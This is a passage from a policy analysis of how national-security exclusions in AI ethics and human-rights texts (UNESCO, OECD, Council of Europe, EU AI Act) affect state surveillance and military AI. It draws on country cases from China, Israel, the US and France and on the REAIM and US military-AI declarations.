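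The exclusions therefore remove less than some critics imply. A person in Europe whose rights a security service has violated can still apply to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The exclusions do remove the treaty's own duties, such as assessing an AI system's risks and keeping enough information for people to challenge its decisions. Ævarsdóttir noted that governments do not have to report on their use of the security exemption, although they must report on what they do about private companies. Babická and Giacomin add that the Strasbourg court has been inconsistent about how much discretion it gives states in security cases, so a restriction does not guarantee protection either.

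The difference between a restriction and a scope exclusion is smaller in a voluntary text. UNESCO's paragraph 11 already follows the restriction model, while the Paris statement of 2025 uses a scope exclusion, so a campaigner can quote only the UNESCO paragraph against a surveillance programme. The campaigner can't make a government answer under either text, because the review that gives a restriction its value has to come from a court, a parliament or some other body with access to the facts.

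### One face-recognition system under both models

Suppose a city's police buy a face-recognition system to find missing people and suspects in serious crimes. Two years later, the country's intelligence service asks to use it to identify people demonstrating outside an embassy.

Under the restriction model, the service first has to find a law that allows such searches and is clear enough for people to know when it might apply. It must then explain what threat the demonstrations pose and why it could not just watch a few known suspects. Whether the search is proportionate depends partly on how many bystanders the cameras capture and how long the service keeps their faces. A judge or oversight body could hear the secret evidence in closed session, and might allow a search for one named suspect but forbid the service to store every face in the crowd.

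Under a scope exclusion, whether the rules apply depends largely on technical arrangements. If the service searches the police's own system, that system must still comply with the EU's AI Act, because the police also use it. If the service takes a copy and runs it exclusively for national security, the copy is outside the act, even if a contractor operates it. The software and its error rate are the same in both cases. The exclusion in the Council of Europe's treaty is looser and applies to activities "related to" protecting national security. On a plain reading, the service's searches could fall outside the treaty even on the shared system, while the police's searches remained covered.

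The demonstrators would not lose all protection. Verfassungsblog argues that EU data protection law still applies when a security agency uses personal data originally collected by a company or a police force, as it would here. They could also complain to the European Court of Human Rights if they found out about the searches. But that would be difficult, and the exclusion removes some of the duties that might have brought the searches to their attention.

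Vogiatzoglou also doubts that many developers will use the exclusion. A company that sells to both police and intelligence services would need one version that complies with the act and another that does not, which may not be profitable. The exclusion could therefore serve "more as a power play" than as something agencies use in practice. This argument is reasonable for a small European market, but weaker where the security customer is rich enough to set the terms, as the Pentagon did when it required AI contracts to permit any lawful use.

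### The gradualist reply

Gradualists accept most of this criticism but still favour signing, because they think a weak agreement with many members is a better start than a strong one with few. Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director quoted in Ævarsdóttir's report, had pushed for strong provisions on national security and admitted that the agreed draft fell short. He still expected the treaty's parties to develop it through regular meetings, as similar committees had done for the Council's conventions on data protection and cybercrime.

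Breadth of participation is the easiest part of the case to support. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* (2024), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, notes that the more rigid a human rights treaty is, the fewer states tend to ratify it. It also notes that negotiators softened the treaty partly to keep the United States involved, though the US Senate seemed unlikely to ratify any new human rights treaty. Such a concession can strip the text of content without bringing in the state that wanted it.

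Political scientists have explained why governments might reasonably begin with soft law. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued in 2000 that international rules vary in how far they bind states, how precise they are, and how much authority they give an outside body to interpret and apply them. Softer rules are easier to agree on and intrude less on sovereignty. They also let governments learn before committing, which matters for a technology that has changed as quickly as AI. The OECD could revise its AI principles twice in five years partly because no parliament had to ratify the changes.

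A 1998 theory by Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink describes how a rule can spread without enforcement. Campaigners first persuade a few governments. If enough join, often about a third of all states, others follow because they want to be seen as respectable members of the group. Eventually, people take the rule for granted. Women's suffrage, for example, took more than 80 years to reach 20 countries, and about 48 more adopted it in the next 20 years.

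Gradualists think a shallow AI agreement can help at each stage. It gives officials a common vocabulary, and its reporting rounds require someone in each ministry to find out what the government's systems do. Domestic allies can also quote it. For example, a Senate committee has put the Pentagon's standard of human judgment into a draft law, though that happened within one country.

The theory is less encouraging about the security carve-outs. Finnemore and Sikkink stress that some states matter more than others because a rule cannot achieve its purpose without them. For military AI these surely include the United States, China and Russia, so 193 adopters of UNESCO's Recommendation do not amount to a tipping point on military use. In *International Soft Law*, Guzman and Meyer (2010) argue that states choose non-binding rules where violations would be damaging or where they may later want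 to renounce the rules. If that is why governments kept AI ethics agreements voluntary, they may never intend to make them binding.

The reply also has a gap. A government could strengthen an agreement in all three of Abbott and Snidal's respects, making it more binding, more precise and easier to enforce, without narrowing the exclusion for national security. Gradualists therefore need cases in which the carve-out itself became smaller.

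Defenders of carve-outs can reply that they can be narrowed later, and their best example is probably the Council of Europe's data protection convention. The original 1981 text let a state exempt whole categories of files by declaration, which could include those of its security services. A 2018 protocol removes that option and applies the convention to national security, with limited exceptions. But the protocol came 37 years after the original text and had not entered into force in 2025.

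### A precedent that hardened and one that did not

Rules on trade in dangerous chemicals developed much as gradualists would hope. The Rotterdam Convention's own history traces the treaty to a voluntary 1985 code on pesticides and 1987 UN guidelines on chemicals. In 1989 two UN agencies added a voluntary procedure, called prior informed consent, that let importing countries decide whether to accept listed chemicals. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, talks on a binding version began in 1996. Governments had by then practiced the procedure for several years. They adopted the treaty in 1998, and it took effect in 2004.

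Export controls on arms and dual-use goods took a different course. During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated them through a committee called CoCom, in which a single member could block a sale. CoCom ended in 1994, and in 1996 its former members, joined by Russia and others, set up the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has remained voluntary. Members agree on lists of sensitive goods and exchange information, but each decides for itself what to export. The arrangement has still had some use, because many governments have copied its lists into their own export laws.

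The two cases differ in what a state risked by accepting a binding rule. A pesticide exporter might lose some sales, whereas a government that gives up control over arms exports may lose an ally or strengthen an enemy. Security uses of AI look more like the second case. Even the Rotterdam Convention excludes chemical weapons, and few people object, since a separate treaty bans them and provides for inspections. That supports the argument for separate defence rules, provided such rules exist.

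The initial content of a soft text may also matter. In *Some reflections*, Boyle counts UN resolutions on outer space among the non-binding texts that form part of law-making. A 1963 resolution called on states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty made that a legal obligation four years later. The security provision was in the voluntary text from the beginning and passed into the treaty with the rest. The two superpowers wanted it, which explains much of the speed, but the case still counts against the view that security provisions must always come later.

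### The sceptical view

Sceptics think that both sides overrate the texts. They argue that an AI ethics agreement nobody can enforce would leave armies as free as before, even if it expressly covered every army. In 1996, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a related argument about treaties, suggesting that states often comply because the treaties ask for little that they would not have done anyway.

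Some commentators have raised similar doubts about the Council of Europe's treaty, which is binding. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights* reported complaints that the treaty lacks enforcement mechanisms. SecurityWeek described it as better than nothing and a useful target for governments acting in good faith, but doubted that it could achieve its stated purpose.

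Governments bargain over these texts, which is hard to explain if the words have no effect. Russia insisted on the words "on a voluntary basis" in a recommendation that was already voluntary, and the United States refused to sign a non-binding statement in Paris. A sceptic could reply that caution takes a foreign ministry very little effort, and that a refusal may be aimed at voters at home. That is plausible for any single episode, but less plausible for years of negotiation by many governments.

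### What each view predicts

The table sets out what supporters of each view should expect to find on the four questions that can test them.

| View | After governments sign | Military agreements | Binding law | Frontier AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carve-outs empty the commitments | Civilian practice may improve; security practice does not | Weak texts that leave the gap open | The same exclusions reappear | Security services stay outside testing and incident reporting |
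| Gradualist | Reporting comes first, then slow change in both areas | More members and more precise rules over time | Later texts narrow the exclusions | Reporting begins with companies and extends to governments |
| Sceptical | No change because of the texts, in either area | Texts repeat what armed forces already do | Enforcement stays weak, whatever the scope | Governments share only what already suits them |
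| Defence needs its own rules | Change in civilian practice only, as intended | Real reviews and duties that fill the gap | Exclusions sit beside effective defence rules | Defence bodies run equivalent tests |
| Each state judges its own security | Governments comply where it suits their security | Success only with reciprocity and verification | Major powers join only if exclusions remain | Cooperation on shared threats, without access to secret systems |

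Critics and sceptics both expect security services to carry on as before, so unchanged surveillance cannot show which of them is right. A better test is to compare uses an agreement covers with uses it exempts, in the same country over the same years. If a government starts publishing impact assessments for welfare software after signing but not for intelligence software, that would support the critics. If it publishes neither, the sceptics have the better explanation. Even a clear difference might not be due to the exemption alone, because secrecy laws and public pressure also affect the two areas differently.

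The gradualist prediction is the hardest to disprove, since its supporters can always ask for more time. The chemicals code took 13 years to become a treaty, and on that schedule UNESCO's Recommendation would have until 2034. But if the prediction is right, governments should begin to report on at least some security uses before then, and they should narrow a text's carve-outs when they revise it. The OECD did not do so in either of its revisions.

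## Whether signatories act on what they signed

A government that endorses an AI ethics text and later uses AI for surveillance or war breaches the text only if that use goes against what the text says. The text may not cover the use, or it may leave the choice to national law.

A signatory's breach of an agreement suggests that the text has little effect even on the uses it covers, as sceptics argue. Harm from a use the text does not cover supports the critics who want the carve-outs removed. Where the text leaves a use to national law, the outcome depends on how strict that law is and whether anyone enforces it.

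It is harder to establish that a text changed anything. Suppose a government endorses the OECD's principles and publishes a register of its algorithms two years later. It might have published the register anyway, because of a scandal, a court ruling or a new minister. To separate these causes, researchers need to compare it with similar governments that did not endorse the text. There are almost none for UNESCO's Recommendation, because all of UNESCO's members adopted it on the same day. The two best-known absentees, the United States and Israel, differ from most members in ways that probably matter more than a recommendation. Many more states have not endorsed the OECD's principles, but those that have are mostly rich democracies, many of which had data protection laws long before 2019.

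China, Israel, the United States and France have each endorsed at least one of the main texts, and journalists or officials have documented a relevant use of AI in all four.

| Country | Text endorsed | Use of AI | Carve-out | Kind of finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | UNESCO | Police surveillance in Xinjiang and elsewhere | Deferral clause; "mass surveillance" has no definition | Against the text, on any ordinary reading |
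| Israel | OECD | Choosing targets in Gaza | Silence on defence | Outside the text, as governments usually read it |
| United States | OECD | Face recognition and visa checks | Deferral clause: duties "appropriate to the context" | Within the text; a breach is arguable |
| France | UNESCO and OECD | Algorithmic video surveillance | Deferral clause | Left to national law, which the police broke at least once |

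### China and mass surveillance

China adopted UNESCO's Recommendation in November 2021 and is not on record as objecting to its sentence on mass surveillance. China's Personal Information Protection Law had taken effect three weeks before the vote. Article 26 of that law allows cameras and identification equipment in public places only if they are needed for public security and marked with signs. Operators may use the images for other purposes only if the people in them consent.

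Rules from 2025 ban cameras in places such as hotel rooms and generally stop companies from making face recognition the only way to prove identity. These limits affect shops and landlords far more than the police, because public security is the purpose the law permits.

The best-documented Chinese system predates UNESCO's text. In 2019 Human Rights Watch published an analysis of an app that police in Xinjiang used to send data to a central platform. Officers recorded details as minor as the colour of a person's car, and the platform flagged behaviour such as using too much electricity. The UN human rights office concluded in August 2022 that China had committed serious human rights violations in the region, possibly including crimes against humanity. Its assessment covered surveillance as well as detention, but relied mostly on evidence from before 2021.

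There is less evidence from after the vote. The New York Times reported that in late 2022 police used face recognition and phone data to find people who had protested against pandemic controls. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned a user, apparently linked to a Chinese government body, who wanted help with a proposal for a system to compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had built the system.

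The Chinese government rejects this account. It told the UN office that its policies in Xinjiang were lawful measures against terrorism and extremism, and that the assessment relied on disinformation. If so, the surveillance would target criminals and would not be "mass" surveillance. UNESCO's text does not define the term, but the platform in Xinjiang collected data on people whom nobody suspected of anything, which is what most people mean by it.

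This is the closest of the four cases to a plain breach. There is no sign that the text had any effect. China's legislature passed the data protection law in August 2021, before UNESCO's members voted, and the later rules leave police powers largely unchanged. An effect can't be ruled out, though, because outsiders can't measure how much surveillance there was in Xinjiang before and after 2021.

### Israel and targeting in Gaza

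Israel endorsed the OECD's principles in 2019 as a member of the organisation. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I, but it accepts that the main rules of humanitarian law on attacks bind its forces as customary law. In a June 2024 statement, the Israeli military said that its data systems are aids for intelligence analysts, and that the analysts must check independently that each target meets the legal and military criteria.

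Israeli officers have talked openly about part of this work. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that a machine had produced 100 targets a day during the May 2021 fighting in Gaza. Analysts had previously found about 50 a year.

The most serious allegations come from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, which relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. The officers said a system called Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. According to them, the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases, and they often spent around 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. They also said commanders accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior fighter.

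The military denied using AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Nobody outside the military has examined the system, so the error rate and the 20-second figure come only from the officers' accounts. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order at the start of the war had let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. This supports the claim about civilian deaths but not the claims about the software. In November 2024, a UN special committee that Israel does not cooperate with criticised AI-assisted targeting with minimal human oversight.

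A system with a known 10% error rate and brief checks would be very hard to reconcile with the OECD's principles if they covered armies. Governments do not think they do, so the allegations fall under humanitarian law, which supporters of separate defence rules consider the right place for them. But that law does not require armies to publish error rates or let outsiders test the software, so nobody can resolve the dispute over what Lavender does.

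### The United States and immigration enforcement

The United States also endorsed the OECD's principles in 2019, which do not exempt border or immigration agencies. No federal statute deals specifically with face recognition, so immigration officers rely on their general powers to question people about their status. The main rule on AI, an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office, requires agencies to test "high-impact" systems, assess their effects before use and offer people a way to appeal. It does not apply to national security systems.

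In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using Mobile Fortify, an app that lets officers photograph someone's face and compare it with government records. The news site 404 Media obtained an internal document stating that people could not refuse a scan and that the government would keep the photos for 15 years, even those of US citizens.

In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security listed the app in its public AI inventory as high-impact and already in use. WIRED noticed from the entry that ICE had not finished the impact assessment. The budget office had given agencies until April 2026 to make their systems comply, so it is debatable whether ICE broke the rule. The department maintains that the app is lawful and that privacy rules limit how officers use and keep the data.

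Visa checks are harder to assess. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that nobody has a right to a student visa. In September 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled that the administration's campaign against pro-Palestinian students and academics violated their freedom of speech. But an official had testified that most of the names his analysts reviewed came from a private website, so AI may have played only a small part.

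The OECD's transparency principle is meant to let people challenge an AI system's results, but a citizen whom Mobile Fortify misidentifies in the street has no obvious way to do so. The principle requires only information "appropriate to the context", so the government could reasonably argue that officers cannot explain an algorithm during an arrest. That argument does not justify withholding the information during the 15 years for which the government keeps the photo.

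ICE could have left the app out of the inventory if the department had been able to class it as a national security system. Because the app was listed, the public learned that the assessment was unfinished. If an intelligence agency used a similar app, the public would probably learn nothing about it from an inventory.

### France and algorithmic video surveillance

France has endorsed both the OECD and UNESCO texts. In May 2023 its parliament authorised the experimental use of algorithmic video surveillance at large events, including the Paris Olympics, until March 2025. The law allowed software to detect eight things, such as abandoned objects, weapons and dangerous crowd movements. It banned face recognition and other biometric identification. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, upheld the scheme.

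The law also required an independent evaluation, and in early 2025 the committee responsible reported very uneven results. The software did fairly well at detecting people who entered forbidden areas, but poorly with abandoned objects. At the railway company SNCF, 62% of 270 alerts about objects were false, and staff found only 21 of them useful.

Laurent Nuñez, then the Paris police chief, had already called the experiment a success and asked for more time. Parliament voted for an extension, but the Constitutional Council struck it down in April 2025 because it had little to do with the transport bill it was attached to. The government then included another extension to the end of 2027 in its bill on the 2030 Winter Olympics.

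French police had also used video analysis software without following the rules. In November 2023 the investigative site Disclose revealed that police had owned BriefCam, a program that can recognise faces, since 2015. The data protection regulator inspected the Interior Ministry and found that police had used the face recognition function at least once without legal authority. In December 2024 it ordered the ministry to comply with the law.

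The Olympic scheme roughly meets the conditions in UNESCO's paragraph 11, since it has a public law, a stated purpose and limits that someone checks. A strict reader of the sentence on mass surveillance could still object that it monitors large crowds. But France's Constitutional Council and data protection authority are both decades older than UNESCO's text, and they applied French and European law. These institutions probably explain more of the contrast with China than anything the two governments adopted in 2021. Even in France, the regulator acted on BriefCam only after journalists had found it.

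### The OECD's implementation report

Four cases cannot represent the dozens of governments that have endorsed these texts. The broadest official review is the implementation report the OECD (2024) prepared for its ministers five years after the principles came out. It drew mainly on a database in which national contact points report their own governments' policies twice a year. By January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, 850 of them from the 46 adherents and the European Union. The secretariat also sent delegates a questionnaire, but only 17 answered its question about the opportunities of generative AI and only seven answered the one about risks.

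The OECD concluded that "evidence indicates progress" on each of the ten principles. The evidence consists largely of strategies, guidelines, funding programmes and laws. For instance, 41 adherents had a national AI strategy, compared with only a few countries in 2017. This shows that governments were active and that many used the OECD's vocabulary, but not whether their systems became fairer or safer. The method could not have found a breach, because no government would report one as a policy initiative. Some adherents admitted that they struggled to turn such general principles into practical measures.

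The report does not assess how armed forces, police or intelligence services use AI, and touches on the subject only briefly. To show progress on human rights, the OECD cited a French framework on face recognition and US State Department advice for companies that sell surveillance products. It also counted a US national security memorandum on protecting the American lead in AI towards implementation of traceability, because the memorandum aimed to improve access to federal data.

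Israel's entry has the same limitation. In a report dated three weeks after the +972 investigation, the OECD credited Israel with a draft policy on AI regulation that draws on the principles. The report and the investigation can both be accurate, since the draft policy concerned civilian regulation.

Other trackers use the word "implementation" even more loosely. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* lists all 38 OECD members as "implementers". The OECD's database has since grown to cover more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, and its staff do some checking. After a contact point added an entry for UNESCO's Recommendation in May 2026, an OECD analyst updated it within a week. But it is much easier for an analyst to correct the description of a policy than to find out whether a police force follows it.

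### UNESCO's readiness assessments and periodic reports

When UNESCO presented its Recommendation in 2021, IPS quoted it as warning of the "dangers of mass surveillance" and of unreliable AI in law enforcement. UNESCO's main tool for following up the Recommendation, the *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), is a long questionnaire on a country's laws, society, economy, education and infrastructure. It has no questions about surveillance, police, armed forces or intelligence services, although it covers details such as the distance to the nearest data centre and the number of "Kaggle grandmasters" (top competitors on a data science website) per head.

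A few questions come close to covering security uses of AI, such as whether the government tells people when AI profiles them or makes decisions about them in public services, and whether courts and regulators can obtain information about how AI systems work. UNESCO encourages countries to add details it has not asked for, so a national team could describe police cameras, but nothing prompts it to. The team UNESCO suggests is also unlikely to know much about them. It includes officials from the ministries for digital policy, education, science and research, along with academics, companies and civil society, but nobody from an interior or defence ministry.

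The questionnaire is sensibly designed for its stated purpose, which is to find out where a government needs help. UNESCO does not intend to rank countries, and each assessment ends with a plan for building institutions. But UNESCO has no separate inspection, so nobody at the organisation checks whether governments follow the sentence on mass surveillance.

The number of countries that have finished is hard to establish. BABL AI's *Global AI Ethics Observatory Expands to Drive Inclusive Governance Frameworks Worldwide* (2024) put the number taking part at more than 55 in November 2024, but a country can take part for a long time before it publishes a report. UNESCO says Chile's took about a year. Reports were still coming out in 2025, including UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). Even if all 55 finished, they would be less than a third of the states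 that adopted the text. Participation is voluntary, so governments with the most to hide can decline to take part.

UNESCO's constitution also requires members to report periodically on how they have acted on its recommendations. It is hard to find a count of the states that have reported on the AI Recommendation, or any published answer about security agencies. These reports would be self-assessments too. Ministers continue to discuss the Recommendation at an annual forum, which Saudi Arabia hosted in September 2026. More than 60 ministers and international representatives attended, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026), and the main ministerial meeting took place in private.

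### Independent indices

Outside researchers have less reason to flatter governments, but they also have less access. The best-known count of AI surveillance is the index in the Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology*. In the 2019 first edition, the political scientist Steven Feldstein found that at least 75 of 176 countries used AI for surveillance. About half of the advanced democracies did, a higher share than among closed autocracies.

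Feldstein's 2022 update found 97 of 179 countries using AI and "big data" surveillance tools. The earlier total did not cover big data tools, so the two are not strictly comparable, and the difference does not establish that surveillance spread despite UNESCO's text. The Carnegie Endowment index does not separate lawful from unlawful uses, so it counts a country whether its police search for one kidnapper under a warrant or track an entire minority.

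The Global Index on Responsible AI comes closer to testing the ethics texts, because its researchers turned the UNESCO and OECD commitments into indicators. They hired a local expert in each of 135 countries to gather evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports that the experts found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases where a country had a relevant law or policy in force.

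The index found the largest gap in governments' own use of AI. About 58% of countries had some rule or guidance on transparency, but only 18% required public bodies to disclose their AI systems. The experts found credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 of the 135 countries. That is probably an undercount, since experts who rely on public sources will miss most of what intelligence services do.

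A country's total score from the Global Center on AI Governance is a poor guide to its conduct. France scored 70 out of 100, the United States 53 and China 44, all above the global average of about 35. China can score above average because the Center credits laws, policies, civil society activity and general conditions, and China has written a lot of AI regulation. A government can therefore raise its score with civilian rules without changing what its security services do.

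The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) sorts countries into tiers, based partly on whether they have endorsed the OECD's principles and UNESCO's Recommendation. This is reasonable for a scorecard of commitments, but endorsement itself raises a country's score. Anyone who used these scores to test whether endorsement improves behaviour would be partly comparing endorsement with itself.

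### Studies of whether endorsement changes policy

No published study appears to have isolated how endorsing the OECD or UNESCO text affects a government's security services. Some research addresses related questions, and most of it is discouraging.

In a 2018 experiment, Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave 63 students and 105 professional software developers a series of ethical dilemmas from their work. Some had first read the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists. Reading it made no measurable difference to their decisions. Unlike studies of governments, the experiment had a comparison group, but it tested individuals who had just read a document. A ministry that must report on an agreement for years might behave differently.

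Governments don't always follow even their own binding AI rules. In 2022, Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University checked whether US agencies had carried out two executive orders and a statute on AI. They could confirm fewer than 40% of the requirements from public sources, though agencies may have met others without publishing anything. These requirements were legally binding, so they ought to be easier to enforce than a voluntary international recommendation.

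Research on human rights treaties is much older and has used better data. Oona Hathaway compared 166 countries in 2002 and found that those that had ratified treaties often behaved no better than the others, and sometimes worse. Beth Simmons found in 2009 that treaties did help in some countries, mainly unstable or partial democracies where citizens had a reason to use them and some chance of success in court. In 2014 Christopher Fariss argued that monitors had become stricter, which had hidden real improvements. Improvements in AI could be hidden in the same way, as researchers learn where to look and find more misuse each year.

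Simmons's findings suggest that an AI text would have the most effect where local campaigners can use it. This is a particular problem for security uses, because campaigners can't go to court over systems they don't know about. The findings also give little reason to expect much from UNESCO's text in China, where courts do not rule against the security services on such matters.

American and British disclosure rules make it possible to compare covered and exempt uses of AI within the same country. In the United States, civilian agencies listed more than 1,700 uses in their 2024 inventories, while the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies did not have to publish theirs. Britain requires government departments to publish records of important algorithms but exempts national security. In both countries, civilian bodies have become more open and security bodies have not, as critics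 of the carve-outs would predict.

The same pattern would probably exist without any international text, since secrecy laws are much older and the American inventories began with an executive order President Trump signed in December 2020. The comparison shows that disclosure stops where the exemption begins, but it does not show that the OECD's omission of defence contributed to this.

Researchers could get better evidence from the eight countries outside the OECD that had adhered to its principles by the end of 2023, among them Brazil, Egypt and Singapore. These governments chose to join, and did so at different times. Researchers could compare each country's policies before and after it joined with those of similar neighbours that had not yet joined. This would work only for policies that governments publish, so it could test the effect on welfare or hiring software but not on most military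 and intelligence systems.

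## Whether agreements on military AI fill the gap

If defence is better served by its own rules, agreements on military AI should have wide and growing support, including from the states that use it most. Since 2023, governments have sought such agreements at a series of summits, through a declaration led by the United States, and at the United Nations. Support has shrunk at the summits, where the texts have become more specific, and grown slightly at the UN, where a yes vote commits a government to almost nothing.

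### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which cover all military uses of AI, not only weapons. More than 50 states endorsed the Call to Action from The Hague in February 2023, and more than 60 endorsed the Blueprint for Action from Seoul in September 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the outcome document on the day (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Reuters).

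More governments joined afterwards. Three weeks later, *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore institute for security studies, counted 40. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45, still well below the Seoul figure. Thirty-one of them belong to the Council of Europe. Britain, France and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed states on the list, and the United States, China, Russia, India and Israel are missing.

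The United States and China both endorsed the 2023 text, according to RSIS. China did not endorse the 2024 text, and the United States did not endorse the 2026 one. Waldersee's article describes the 2023 and 2024 summits together, in terms that fit only the 2024 summit in Seoul, so it gives the impression that China never endorsed a text.

Some delegates in A Coruña told Reuters that the number of signatories was low because tension between the United States and its European allies had made governments hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions the fear at the time that the United States might annex Greenland. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments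 want responsible limits but do not want to limit themselves more than their adversaries do.

Support could recover if the quarrel over Greenland passes. But if Afina is right, governments will leave whenever a text becomes more useful. That would contradict gradualists, who expect agreements to gain members as they become more precise. RSIS rejects the reassuring explanation that states have simply moved the subject to the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the UN resolutions, and meant them to bring ideas from the summits to more countries.

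### The prisoner's dilemma

In the standard version of the dilemma, two rival states each choose between restraint and racing. Restraint might mean full testing and a human decision before every strike, while racing means deploying as fast as possible. In the table, each outcome has a score from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | State B restrains | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A restrains | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
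| State A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

State A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B shows restraint, A gets 4 instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 2 instead of 1. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had shown restraint.

This result assumes that restraint reduces military strength, that the two states choose only once, and that neither can make its choice depend on the other's. It also assumes that no ally or outside body can reward restraint or punish racing.

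The assumption about strength is doubtful for some kinds of restraint. Testing, for example, finds weapons that would miss or hit their own side. A government that takes this seriously might prefer shared restraint to racing alone, and that preference swaps the 3s and 4s in the table. Each state then does best by matching its rival, whether the rival races or shows restraint. Game theorists call this an assurance game. To choose restraint, each state needs only enough confidence that the other will do the same, and even a non-binding declaration could provide some of that confidence.

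Rivals also face each other for years. Suppose each state holds back until it catches the other racing, and then races forever. If the scores measure yearly benefit, a state that cheats gains one point in the first year and loses one in every later year. It gains nothing overall by cheating if its government values each year at least half as much as the one before. But the threat of retaliation works only if states can detect cheating, which is hard when it happens in software.

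The dilemma is a poor explanation of what happened in A Coruña. A state does not fall behind its rivals by training its operators or keeping records, and the text was voluntary. The list of endorsers fits the dilemma only partly. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania border Russia and did not endorse the text, as one would expect from the dilemma. But Finland and Norway also border Russia and endorsed it, as did Ukraine, which was fighting Russia at the time. Brekelmans's argument is stronger against a ban on autonomous weapons, because a state that accepted the ban would give up weapons a rival might keep.

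### What the texts contain

| Text | Main content | Nuclear weapons | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | Human responsibility and oversight; national strategies | No mention | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Legal reviews, senior oversight, testing, ability to deactivate | No mention in the final version | 58 by late 2024 | Yes, as author | No |
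| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | Risk assessments, human control, measures to build confidence between states | Humans keep control of decisions to use them | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | Training, audit trails, incident reporting, a responsible official | No mention | 45 | No | No |

The Call to Action was mostly a statement of shared concerns. Its endorsers recognised both sides of Brekelmans's dilemma, that adopting AI too slowly could put an army at a disadvantage and that adopting it too early could cause accidental harm. In Seoul, governments were more specific about risk assessments and added that AI should not help anyone acquire weapons of mass destruction.

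The A Coruña text, which REAIM (2026) published as *Pathways to Action*, is the most practical of the three. *Pathways to Action* recommends that endorsers give operators structured training before they use a system, test each system for defined uses, and keep audit trails so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. It also proposes that ministries appoint someone like a "Chief Responsible AI Officer", and it says software that supports commanders' decisions should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement".

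A defence ministry could satisfy much of this with little effort. Governments are to "consider" risk assessments and "encourage" clear chains of command. The paragraph on legal reviews is firmer, since states are to conduct them, but only in line with their existing obligations and national procedures. No paragraph provides for anyone outside the state to check compliance.

The text also has its own carve-out. Governments should exchange information on their policies and methods of legal review "where consistent with national security", and the same condition applies to visits to each other's facilities. Some limit is reasonable, because no army will show a visitor everything. But supporters of separate rules want military AI discussed in a forum of defence specialists partly because those specialists can handle secrets, and even under this text each state decides alone what to reveal.

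The summits also retreated on nuclear weapons. The Global Commission on REAIM, an expert panel that the Dutch government set up after the first summit, recommended a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. RSIS notes that *Pathways to Action* omits this recommendation, along with the commission's proposals for a permanent dialogue and a network of experts. RSIS is not surprised by the nuclear omission, because nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on their arsenals. But the United States and Britain had accepted a non-binding sentence on human control in Seoul 17 months earlier. The summit could have repeated that sentence without endorsing a binding agreement, and the public record does not show why it didn't.

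### The US-led Political Declaration

The United States announced its own text, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, at the first REAIM summit and reissued it with the first group of endorsers in November 2023. Its ten measures closely follow the Pentagon's principles and weapons directive. Under the declaration, endorsing states should conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train personnel, test systems throughout their life, and be able to deactivate any that behave in unintended ways. An early version included human control over nuclear decisions, but the final one does not.

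The declaration covers more than weapons. Its definition of military AI includes software that supports commanders' decisions, systems that combine intelligence and surveillance data, and payroll and recruitment systems. By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including Israel but not China, Russia or India. If Israel's targeting software works as the officers who spoke to +972 described, the declaration is a better standard for judging it than the OECD's principles, because it was written for armed forces. But it has no complaints procedure, so nobody is responsible for making that judgment.

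It is unclear whether the United States still actively supports the declaration. The Trump administration does not appear to have publicly withdrawn the US endorsement, but a recent statement that it still promotes the text is hard to find. US support matters more here than for most agreements because the United States wrote the declaration, recruited the endorsers and hosted their first meeting in March 2024. Other governments could run it without the United States, as the Netherlands and South Korea run REAIM, but none has visibly tried.

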